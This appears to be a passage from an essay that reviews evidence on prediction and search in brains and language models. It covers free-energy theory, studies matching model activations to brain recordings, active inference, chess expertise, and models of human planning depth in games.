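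Suppose you hear a rustle in the garden, where the visitor is a cat 80 percent of the time and a fox 20 percent. A cat would make this sound with probability 0.1 and a fox with probability 0.6. The sound has a total probability of 0.2, so the surprise is 2.32 bits. If you keep your original beliefs after hearing it, F is 2.80 bits. If you raise the probability of a fox to 60 percent, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to its minimum of 2.32 bits. On this account, perception is the process of lowering F. Friston applies the same idea to slower changes, from learning to the evolution of the species.

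The circuit model could be wrong even if the free-energy theory is right, and vice versa. If physiologists looked hard for error neurons and found none, that would be strong evidence against predictive coding, but the brain could still reduce free energy by some other mechanism. And finding error neurons in the visual cortex wouldn't show that planning a holiday is also prediction.

### Matching language models to brains

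Language allows a more direct comparison, because a person and a language model can receive the same words. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with recordings of people's brains as they read or heard sentences and stories. The researchers gave each model the same text, fitted a weighted sum of its activations to the recordings, and tested the fit on material they had left out. Models that predicted the next word better also matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks didn't correlate with the match. The researchers concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

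Noise in brain recordings limits how well any model can predict them. The best models reached nearly 100 percent of that limit in two of the three datasets, but in the most reliable dataset the limit was a correlation of 0.32 between predicted and actual activity. Models with random parameters, which had learned nothing about words, also scored well above chance.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer a different explanation. Predicting words requires a model to pick up grammar, topic and meaning, and the brain needs those features too, whatever its objective is. They took 97 sets of features from various language systems and tested each against brain scans of five people listening to stories. Sets that predicted the next word better also matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.85. But the match correlated at 0.86 with how useful the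 features were for reconstructing the other sets, and at 0.78 with how well they reconstructed the features of an English-to-German translation program. None of the listeners spoke German fluently, so a high correlation with performance on a task isn't good evidence that the brain's objective is to do that task.

Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layers are best at predicting the next word, so if a brain area represents such predictions, those layers should explain some of its activity that earlier layers can't. In the smaller GPT-2, the ninth of 12 layers matched the brain best, and adding the twelfth didn't improve the match anywhere in the cortex. They argue that the matches between GPT-2 and the brain don't support predictive coding, though they don't count this result as evidence against it.

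More recent results favour their explanation. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found that the match with the brain follows a model's knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than its world knowledge or reasoning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that, over 300 billion tokens of training, the match peaks between 2 and 8 billion tokens and then levels off or declines. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that the match also stops improving with model size at about 3 billion parameters. Prediction normally keeps improving well past both points, and the match should too if it exists because both the brain and the models predict words. Merlin (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, had already separated prediction from the match with the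 brain by altering models in ways that affected some kinds of information and not others.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports more negative results. It required a match between model features and brain recordings to beat strict controls, such as model features shifted in time or random features of the same size. None of 146 combined results passed, although recordings from one session did match those from another. But the models' features had a positive raw score in only 35 of 414 comparisons, far fewer than the earlier studies would suggest, so this analysis may have been insensitive.

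### Brain activity before a word is heard

Brain activity that reveals a word before the listener hears it might show that the brain predicts, which a match between features can't do. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, first asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words of a podcast from the words before it. They were right 28 percent of the time on average, compared with 6 percent for always guessing "the". The most common human guess matched GPT-2's about half the time.

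The researchers then played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, who just listened. A numerical description of each word's meaning predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's guess was wrong, the activity before the word fitted the wrong guess better than the actual word. This seems to be what we would expect if the brain predicts words.

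A statistical program can use the next word to predict present brain activity even if the brain expects nothing, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. If the next word is "Holmes", the current one is probably "Sherlock", and the brain is processing the sound of "Sherlock" right now. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech itself. A recording of a voice makes no predictions, yet the earlier sound could still be predicted from upcoming words, and more accurately when those words were easy to guess, just as with brains. The effect remained even after removing from each word's description whatever the previous word could predict. The same problem may affect the result about wrong guesses, since GPT-2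 also derives those from the earlier words.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, found that the activity before a word mostly doesn't resemble the activity it causes once heard. A program fitted to activity 300 milliseconds after a word's onset worked on earlier activity only within about 400 milliseconds of the onset. The brain could still form a brief expectation, or store one in a different form from a word it hears. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) had concluded from scans of 304 people that the brain predicts several words ahead. Azizpour and colleagues couldn't reproduce that finding. In recordings with finer timing, information about a future word helped predict brain activity only once the listener had heard the word.

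Other evidence still suggests that listeners predict. People read predictable words faster, and unexpected words cause stronger brain responses. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, argues that the recordings are correlational and that the question needs experiments that intervene. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about problem solving, because most of these studies concern the brain's language areas, and understanding a story is a very different task from finding a proof.

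### How a predictor acts

The theory covers action as well as perception. A brain that expects one thing and senses another can change its expectation, or it can act to make the expectation come true. Friston and others call the second option active inference. On this account, when you raise your arm, your brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is right.

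Planning is harder to explain this way, since there is no error to correct before anything has happened. The theory therefore scores each possible plan by its expected free energy. One common form is

G(plan) = E[−log p(o)] − expected information gain

where p(o) is now the probability with which the organism expects to experience an outcome, given the kind of creature it is. Food, warmth and company have high probabilities, so plans that lead to them score low, which is good. The information gain is how much the plan should reduce uncertainty about the world.

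Suppose your keys are in one of eight places, all equally likely. You expect to have them in view with probability 0.8 and not to with probability 0.2. Looking in one drawer will probably leave you without them. Its expected surprise is 2.07 bits and it provides 0.54 bits of information, so G, the surprise minus the information, is 1.53. Asking a housemate who knows where they are leaves you without them for now, a surprise of 2.32 bits, but provides 3 bits of information, so G is −0.68. Asking is the better choice because its G is lower. Minimizing G can therefore favor gathering information first, without a separate rule for curiosity.

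But expected free energy only scores plans, and something still has to propose them. It doesn't reduce the number of possible plans. If there are 10²⁰, a brain that used it would also need to skip scoring most of them, extend the promising ones, or remember what worked before.

The same is true of planning as inference, a related idea that treats success as something already observed and asks which actions best explain it. By Bayes' rule,

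p(path | success) = p(path) · p(success | path) / p(success)

This has the same form as the ideal distribution of texts that pass a check. The first factor is the policy, the second is the verifier, and p(success) is the total probability of passing. If only one path succeeds, the formula gives it a probability of 1, but you can't compute that without finding the path. In practice, a planner has to approximate the distribution by sampling with a verifier, tree search or amortised search. Describing planning as prediction therefore doesn't remove the need to search. Clark himself lists long-term planning and explicit reasoning among the areas the theory still has to be extended to cover.

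### The dark room

If brains try to avoid surprise, why don't people stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing would ever surprise them? In 2012, Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this dark-room problem in the form of a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since raised it again, according to the book review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

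Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable the input is from how surprising it is to a particular creature, whose expectations include evolved ones, such as an aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration. Suppose a walk outside offers 16 equally likely sights, while the room offers only darkness. The walk's input has 4 bits of entropy and the room's has none. But if a person's model gives each of those sights a probability of 1/20 and gives sitting hungry in the dark 1/1,000, the walk produces 4.3 bits of surprise per moment and the room produces 10. A person would therefore leave the room, though a bat might stay because it expects darkness.

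This answers the objection but raises a worse one. If researchers infer people's expectations from their behaviour, they can conclude that someone who goes out expects variety and that a hermit expects quiet, and the theory fits whatever people do. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy responds that researchers should first establish expectations on independent grounds. For example, there is separate evidence that people expect others to be looking at them, so a researcher can use that expectation to explain something else.

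That is a good standard, and specific models can meet it. Rao and Ballard's network had to reproduce measured responses using expectations it had learned from photographs. The general principle that the brain only predicts is harder to test, because any reward can be rewritten as an expectation by giving outcomes with higher rewards higher probabilities. A theory in which people seek reward can then predict exactly the same choices as one in which they fulfil expectations. Once "prediction" includes wanting in this way, the principle no longer rules out much.

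### Prediction as training

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applied this neuroscience to language models in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that people who dismiss AI as next-token prediction confuse several levels of explanation. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, much as companies shape AI systems to be useful. Neither could build in everything needed, so each relied on learning. Alexander says the most powerful learning process is prediction, with people predicting the next sensation and AI predicting the next token. In his account, this learning builds a model of the world, and thinking takes place in that model.

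Evolution built the brain, and people may learn to add partly by predicting a teacher's next word, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction or guessing what the teacher will say. Alexander gives an example in which the model's task is just to predict a token, the line break in a page of text. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks its position in the line using curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates these curves to compare the position with the line's length. This is very different from using a table of which tokens usually follow which.

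Alexander is right that a training objective doesn't describe the computation that training produces, and this point doesn't depend on neuroscience. A network trained to predict could look up answers, follow heuristics or search, and we have to examine its internal computation to find out which. The comparison with people is weaker because it assumes that prediction is the brain's main way of learning, which the studies of language haven't shown. Even if it is, the comparison shows only that prediction can lead to good reasoning in a brain with a body and decades of experience, which doesn't establish that it does so in a transformer trained on text.

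Jan Kulveit uses the same parallel to correct Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. Kulveit replied that brains also minimise prediction error, and that predicting the activity of the cells in a human retina is, in the limit, just as hard as predicting the next word on the internet. For example, when someone reads a web page that lists hashes followed by their plaintexts, predicting their retina's activity perfectly would also require working out each plaintext from its hash. Which task is harder depends on how well each must be done. Predicting sensations well enough to live as a person is easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but it isn't clearly easier or harder than predicting text as well as GPT-4 did, since people and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task.

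Yudkowsky agreed that the general comparison of difficulty would be false, but said he was arguing only against the belief that imitating people caps a system at human ability. Kulveit's objection does not refute that argument, but it rules out the suggestion that text is special in setting no upper limit on ability. The differences between people and models must then come from what each predicts, how each is built and how much computation it has.

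### Reward, needs and action

The analogy between a brain and a base model is weakest for bodily needs. A base model fully meets its training objective by correctly predicting a faulty proof, but a hungry person who correctly predicts that there will be no dinner still needs to eat. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes between minimizing free energy without preferences, which leads an agent to represent the world accurately, and minimizing it with preferences, which leads the agent to bring about outcomes it favours. Next-token training resembles the first case and reinforcement learning moves a model towards the second, so a model trained with both is more like a brain than a base model is.

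Some neuroscientists describe the brain in terms of reward from the start. *Dark control* treats the default mode network, a group of brain regions active when people let their minds wander, as a reinforcement learning agent. It attributes people's frequent thoughts about others to the high value of social information. A free-energy theorist could describe the same habit as an expectation about social life, so the choice of vocabulary again settles little.

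Acting also changes what a learner can learn from. A child who wonders what happens when a cup falls can drop one, then drop it again to check. A base model learns from text that people wrote, and its predictions during training don't affect which text it is trained on next. In reinforcement learning, a model does learn from the results of its own attempts, but developers usually choose the problems and decide what counts as success.

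## How people search when they solve problems

Psychologists can study whether people search by watching them work on hard problems, whatever rule the brain learns by. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began having people think aloud while solving problems, and analysed the transcripts step by step. Many of the ideas in the General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957, came from those transcripts.

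### Problem solving as heuristic search

In 1976 Newell and Simon set out the general theory behind this work. They said that stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. The problem space is the set of situations the generator can reach. A chess player has a good test for a win, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so the player has to generate alternatives and evaluate them.

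How much searching a problem takes depends on the generator. To solve 7x + 2 = 4x + 14, you could try one number after another. Or you could compare the equation with the form you want, which is x alone on the left and a number on the right. You don't want the 4x on the right, so you subtract it from both sides. Then you subtract the 2 from both sides and divide by 3 to get x = 4. You never try an alternative step, so the search tree has a single branch. Newell and Simon called this method means-ends analysis. You find a difference between the present situation and the goal, then choose an action that reduces it.

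Most problems are less orderly, and their search trees branch at every step. Newell and Simon thought the task of intelligence is to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". They concluded that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. Chess programs of the time sometimes built trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred.

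A grandmaster has to be selective because, with 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 810,000 ways to continue for four turns. Considering only three moves each turn leaves 81. Cutting 30 options to three reduces the search by 3.3 bits per turn, the same kind of reduction that a good policy gives Levin tree search. But the three moves have to be the right ones, so the player needs a way to pick them before examining them.

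### Recognition in chess

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had looked for this ability in the 1940s. He found that world-class players arrived at good moves much sooner than weaker experts, though they did not consider many more moves. He judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot also tested memory. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) reproduces one of the test positions, which had 22 pieces. Euwe, de Groot (a weak master), an expert and an average player looked at it briefly and tried to rebuild it about half a minute later. Four people is a tiny sample, but other researchers have obtained the same general result many times. Andy Matuschak writes in his notes on this research that masters could reliably rebuild a position after five seconds and novices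 couldn't, but that masters also failed when the pieces were placed at random. Later experiments, however, found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even with random positions.

The usual explanation is that masters remember groups of pieces. To find these groups, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave two tasks to three players, from a master to a novice. In one, the player copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers noted each glance back at it. In the other, the player saw a position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory, and the researchers noted the long pauses. Pieces placed within about two seconds of each other tended to be related on the board, for instance by defending one another. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. If a person can hold seven items in mind, remembering chunks of three pieces instead of single pieces raises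 the total from a third of de Groot's position to nearly all of it.

*It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) describes Chase and Simon's theory that chunks also help a player choose a move, because recognizing a familiar pattern brings to mind a move associated with it. Choosing moves this way is amortised search, learned from years of play. Simon estimated that a master needs around 50,000 patterns, which take 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice to learn.

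Chase and Simon wrote that a master choosing a move is engaged in a forward search guided by familiar patterns. Some psychologists went further and argued that recognition explains nearly all of expert play. Simon helped to found both the theory of problem solving as search and the theory of expertise as recognition, and saw no contradiction between them.

### What fast chess can and can't show

If recognition matters most, players should keep most of their skill when they have no time to calculate. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) tested this with results from blitz tournaments, where a player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the normal time. In three samples, blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

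That correlation is impressive, but it only compares players with one another, so it doesn't measure how much calculation adds to each player's strength. If every player became 300 points weaker without time to calculate, the correlation would still be perfect. Burns also predicted that blitz would narrow the gaps between players, though less among the strongest, and found both effects in the data. If the gaps shrink when players search less, then search produces some of the difference in skill, and Burns calls it "undoubtedly important".

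Blitz doesn't remove calculation. Chang and Lane report from their earlier research that speed players make most moves very quickly and save their time for a few key ones, and that stronger players calculate both more and better. Exhibitions in which one player faces many opponents at once may not remove it either. Garry Kasparov played about 100 rating points below his usual strength in such events, which supporters of recognition called a slight loss. Critics answered that the drop would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth.

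Thinking time is also hard to interpret. Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and a co-author analyzed more than 215,000 moves in professional chess and found that faster moves tended to be better, according to Silicon Canals. But players move at once when they see a good move and keep thinking when they see nothing convincing, so a long pause may be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of error.

Among beginners, recognition seems to explain more than planning. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports a study of university students in which the ability to rebuild real chess positions accounted for 35 percent of the differences in rating, while time spent planning did not predict rating. But planning time is a poor measure of how far ahead someone has looked.

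### Inferring how far ahead people plan

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, found a way to estimate this from the moves alone. They used four-in-a-row, the game that Chen and colleagues later gave to language models. It takes a minute to learn and is simple enough to model, but its roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions leave plenty of room to plan deeply.

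Their model of a player scores any position with a heuristic, a weighted count of features such as three pieces in a row. It then builds a tree as follows:

1. It scores the positions that candidate moves lead to, and drops those that score much lower than the best.
2. It takes the most promising line so far and adds the opponent's replies.
3. It gives the move the value of the reply that is worst for the player, and goes back to whichever line now looks best.

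In the paper's illustration, a move that first scores 2.3 falls to 0.3 once the search includes White's replies. If another move still scores 1.8, the search switches to that one. The model also makes human mistakes, because its scores contain random noise and it drops some features at random before each move, much as a distracted player would overlook them.

For each person, the researchers adjusted the feature weights, the size of the tree, the pruning threshold, the noise and the rate of oversights until the model fitted that person's moves as well as possible. They then ran the fitted model and used the length of the line it rated highest as an estimate of the person's planning depth. They did not observe the depth directly, so this estimate depends on whether the model is right.

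The evidence for the model is good. On a board of 36 squares, it predicted 40.8 percent of the moves it had not been fitted to. It did worse when the researchers removed either the tree search or the oversights. People familiar with the game could tell its moves from human ones only 55.4 percent of the time. The model also predicted things it had never been fitted to. Bigger trees went with longer thinking times (a correlation of 0.35), and the squares the model searched resembled the squares people looked at (0.54).

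Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, enough to score 63 percent against their former selves, and their planning depth rose by about one move. The researchers attribute 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' heuristics did not improve. Depth also rose by almost one move among 1,000 users of a phone app over their first 100 games. These users did improve their heuristics, perhaps because they started with worse ones. Neither group planned more deeply by playing more slowly, and the laboratory group got faster.

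The results were less neat when the researchers varied the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move. The estimated depth rose with the time, as it should if it measures calculation, but people played no better. In the model, this is because people also overlooked more features when they had more time. That may be true, but researchers can usually find an explanation like this in a model with several adjustable parts.

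The model's estimates of search depth are less reliable than the changes it finds in depth. It fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. It often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When the researchers added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with practice. Kuperwajs and Schütt later compared the model with a deep neural network and used the differences to find the model's weaknesses, which led to several additions, including changes to how it plans near the end of a game.

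Practice improved recognition as well. In a memory test, experienced players were better at rebuilding exactly the features that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that a player who sees these features more clearly can evaluate more positions per second and therefore look further ahead. For the language models that Chen and colleagues tested, by contrast, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to success.

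### Planning when thinking is costly

Thinking takes time and effort, so a sensible planner has to decide which possibilities are worth thinking about. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues treated this decision as a problem with an optimal solution. They gave each further step a planner looks along a path a penalty, and defined the best strategy as the one that earns the most after subtracting these penalties.

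Suppose a planner must choose between two routes. One ends in a known reward of 5, and the other ends in a hidden reward that is equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10. Looking at the hidden reward changes the planner's choice only if it turns out to be 10, which improves the result by 5 points a quarter of the time. Looking is therefore worth 1.25 points on average, and if looking would lose more points than that, the planner should take the 5 without looking. If the known reward is 10, looking is worth nothing. A planner who follows this rule will stop searching when one option is clearly ahead, with most of the tree unexplored.

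Such a theory is hard to test because thoughts are invisible. In Callaway's first task, there were only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion orders in which to think about them. The researchers therefore hid the rewards on a map and had people click to reveal each one, with a three-second wait as the penalty for each click. In the basic version, people clicked on the most promising path 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for random clicking. They earned within one point per round of the maximum possible for the number of clicks they made. They tended to stop when the best path was well ahead of the next best.

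They also changed their method to suit the map. They checked all the first steps before going deeper when the large rewards lay at the first step of each path, and followed one path to its end when the large rewards lay there. If the rules let them click anywhere, they started at the end and worked backwards, as one can in the star-graph task. They tended to work forwards even without a reason to, but this did little harm. The theory of costs fitted most of the conditions well, while no single search procedure fitted them all.

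Felso extends the approach to differences between people by letting the effort of looking ahead vary from person to person. Someone who plans too little by ordinary standards may be planning the right amount given how tiring they find it. This is plausible, but like the free-energy answer to the dark-room problem, it can fit almost any behaviour unless the effort inferred for each person also predicts what that person will do in another task.

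### First moves in an unfamiliar game

A player new to a game has no patterns specific to it to recognize. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 variants of tic-tac-toe. Some games used a ten-by-ten board, some gave the second player an extra move, and in some, whoever made a line first lost.

Their model of a newcomer looks only one step ahead. It scores each legal move by how far it advances the player's own line and how far it blocks the opponent's, then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To judge whether a game is fair, the model simulates about six quick games between two such players and counts the results. Its judgements explained 81 percent of the variance in 238 people's judgements of games they had never played, about as much as the noise in the data allows.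 A model that searched about five moves deep explained 65 percent and needed roughly 500 times as many evaluations.

In 37 of 41 games, the one-step model also best described how 302 people played. It did worse in some of the games where making a line loses. Towards the end of a game, deeper models did about as well, perhaps because fewer moves were left to consider. Collins and colleagues point out that all the games belong to a familiar family, so the players were not completely new to them.

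Van Opheusden's players searched an estimated four to six moves ahead after only a few hours of practice, which doesn't quite fit the idea that newcomers look one step ahead and practised players look further. Part of the gap must come from the studies' models, which score positions differently and stop searching at different points. Comparing depths within one study is safer than comparing them between two.

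### Learned guesses and short comparisons

Still, most of this evidence fits a common structure. Learned knowledge brings a few options to mind, a short search compares them, and the search stops when the result seems unlikely to change. Recordings of brain activity are also compatible with this structure. The review *Planning in the brain* (Mattar and Lengyel, 2022) concludes that the brain represents future states in a way that is "focused, depth-limited, and serial", though the data aren't yet sufficient to settle the details. The fit between the evidence and this structure may be partly circular. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) notes that tree search has become the main framework for modelling human planning, so researchers mostly compare one kind of tree search with another.

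Chess engines such as Leela have a similar structure, in which a network proposes moves and a tree search examines them. *CogniPlay* (2025) describes programs built to play more like humans by using a network to discard some moves at each level of the tree. An even closer parallel is a model of human thinking time by Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar. Their network can pause before acting and simulate a sequence of actions drawn from its own policy, so the policy that chooses its actions also generates the sequences it uses for planning.

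People search far less than these systems do. A chess program may run 100,000 searches for a single move, while a grandmaster examines perhaps a hundred branches. People can search less partly because they learn more from each failure. Newell and Simon observed that programs used what they learned at one position only at that position, and had to rediscover the same fact elsewhere in the tree. A person who sees that a move fails because it exposes the king can reject every other move with the same fault, and may still remember it next week. A language model can reread a failure in its own text, but its parameters don't change unless someone trains it again.

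People can also gather new information. Each click in Callaway's task revealed a fact that people could not have worked out by thinking, and such a fact can replace a lot of search.

Board games also leave out the choice of how to represent a problem, because the rules supply the moves. Newell and Simon gave the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, where the problem is whether 31 tiles, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying arrangements would take practically forever. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one of each, so the tiles can't cover the board. The person who sees this has changed the problem space, and Newell and Simon admitted that the search may simply have moved to the space of possible representations. They called that space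 largely unexplored, and the studies of planning in games do little to explore it.

### Is it all prediction?

Planning as inference can redescribe any choice of a plan as a prediction, so nothing people do could count against the claim that they plan by prediction in this sense. A more testable claim is that people go straight from a situation to a response by a learned guess. It would count against this claim if people's choices depended on consequences they worked out while thinking, or if they could pursue a new goal sensibly without first practising it.

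There is evidence of both. Van Opheusden's model predicted people's moves less well without its search tree, and the newcomers in Collins's study pursued goals they had only just read about. The second result is weaker evidence because looking one step ahead is barely a search and the goals resembled familiar ones. Each step of thought may well be a learned guess about what to consider next, as a defender of the claim could reply to both results. But using a series of such guesses to generate options, compare them and change course accordingly is searching.

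The claim would regain support if a network that doesn't look ahead could predict people's moves, thinking times and eye movements as well as a search model does. Researchers would first have to examine the network's internal computations to check that it doesn't look ahead, because even without a search program, Leela's network represents moves several turns ahead.
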